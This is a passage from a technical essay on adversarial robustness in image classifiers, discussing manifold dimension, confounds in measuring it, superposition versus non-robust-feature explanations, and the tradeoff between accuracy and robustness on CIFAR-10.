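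A toy model explains why dimension might matter. Suppose the manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point in a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Two random points in the cube have an expected squared difference of 1/6 along each dimension. The ellipsoid has no extent along D − d of the dimensions, so these add (D − d)/6 to its expected squared distance from a random point. Along the other d, it extends far enough to remove most or all of the difference. With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small and about 50 when d = D, so a random image lies closer to a higher-dimensional manifold. But a squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, four times the largest change that an attack of 8/255 allows. The model therefore predicts the direction of the trend but does not explain adversarial examples of the usual size.

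Lower dimension is correlated with robustness across the 18 networks, but this is not enough to conclude that lower dimension causes robustness. Robust training also changes gradient length, curvature and confidence, and many of the networks were trained with similar methods.

The sampling method may also create part of the correlation. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, so its samples remain almost pure noise. A robust network needs larger changes, which can add common patterns to the samples and lower the ratio. A network with larger logits also reaches a probability of 0.9 sooner. The robust networks typically gave correctly classified test images a probability of 60–70%, while standard ones often gave 95% or more, so a threshold of 0.9 is much stricter for the robust networks. A better test would equalise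 the networks' confidence and train them directly for a lower dimension.

### Where the accounts make different predictions

These explanations could all be true of the same network, but they predict different results for some interventions. If superposition is the main cause, widening a network while keeping the data fixed should make it more robust, because its features would overlap less. If the cause is non-robust features in the data, extra width should help little, since a wider network can still use them. Von Berg and colleagues did find that inputs were further from the decision boundary in wider networks, but their theorem about fitting training data predicts the same trend without referring to superposition.

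The relabelling experiment separates the two accounts less clearly. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. If so, a network with a very different internal arrangement should learn little from the relabelled images. If the perturbations are instead predictive patterns themselves, any network that can detect them should learn from them. Correct labels or early stopping would have prevented the fragility in Nakkiran's black and white images, but neither should remove a non-robust feature that really predicts the class.

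The accounts also differ on whether robustness must reduce accuracy. If no robust feature predicts the label perfectly, some gap in accuracy will remain however good the training. If the gap comes from poor generalisation, it should shrink as data and methods improve. In experiments by Yang and colleagues in 2020, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 83.5%. By 2026 the leading standard and robust networks reached 99.5% and 93.6%, so the gap had fallen from about 10 points to 6. But the robust network's error rate had risen from 2.7 times the standard network's to about 13 times, so these figures do not settle the question.
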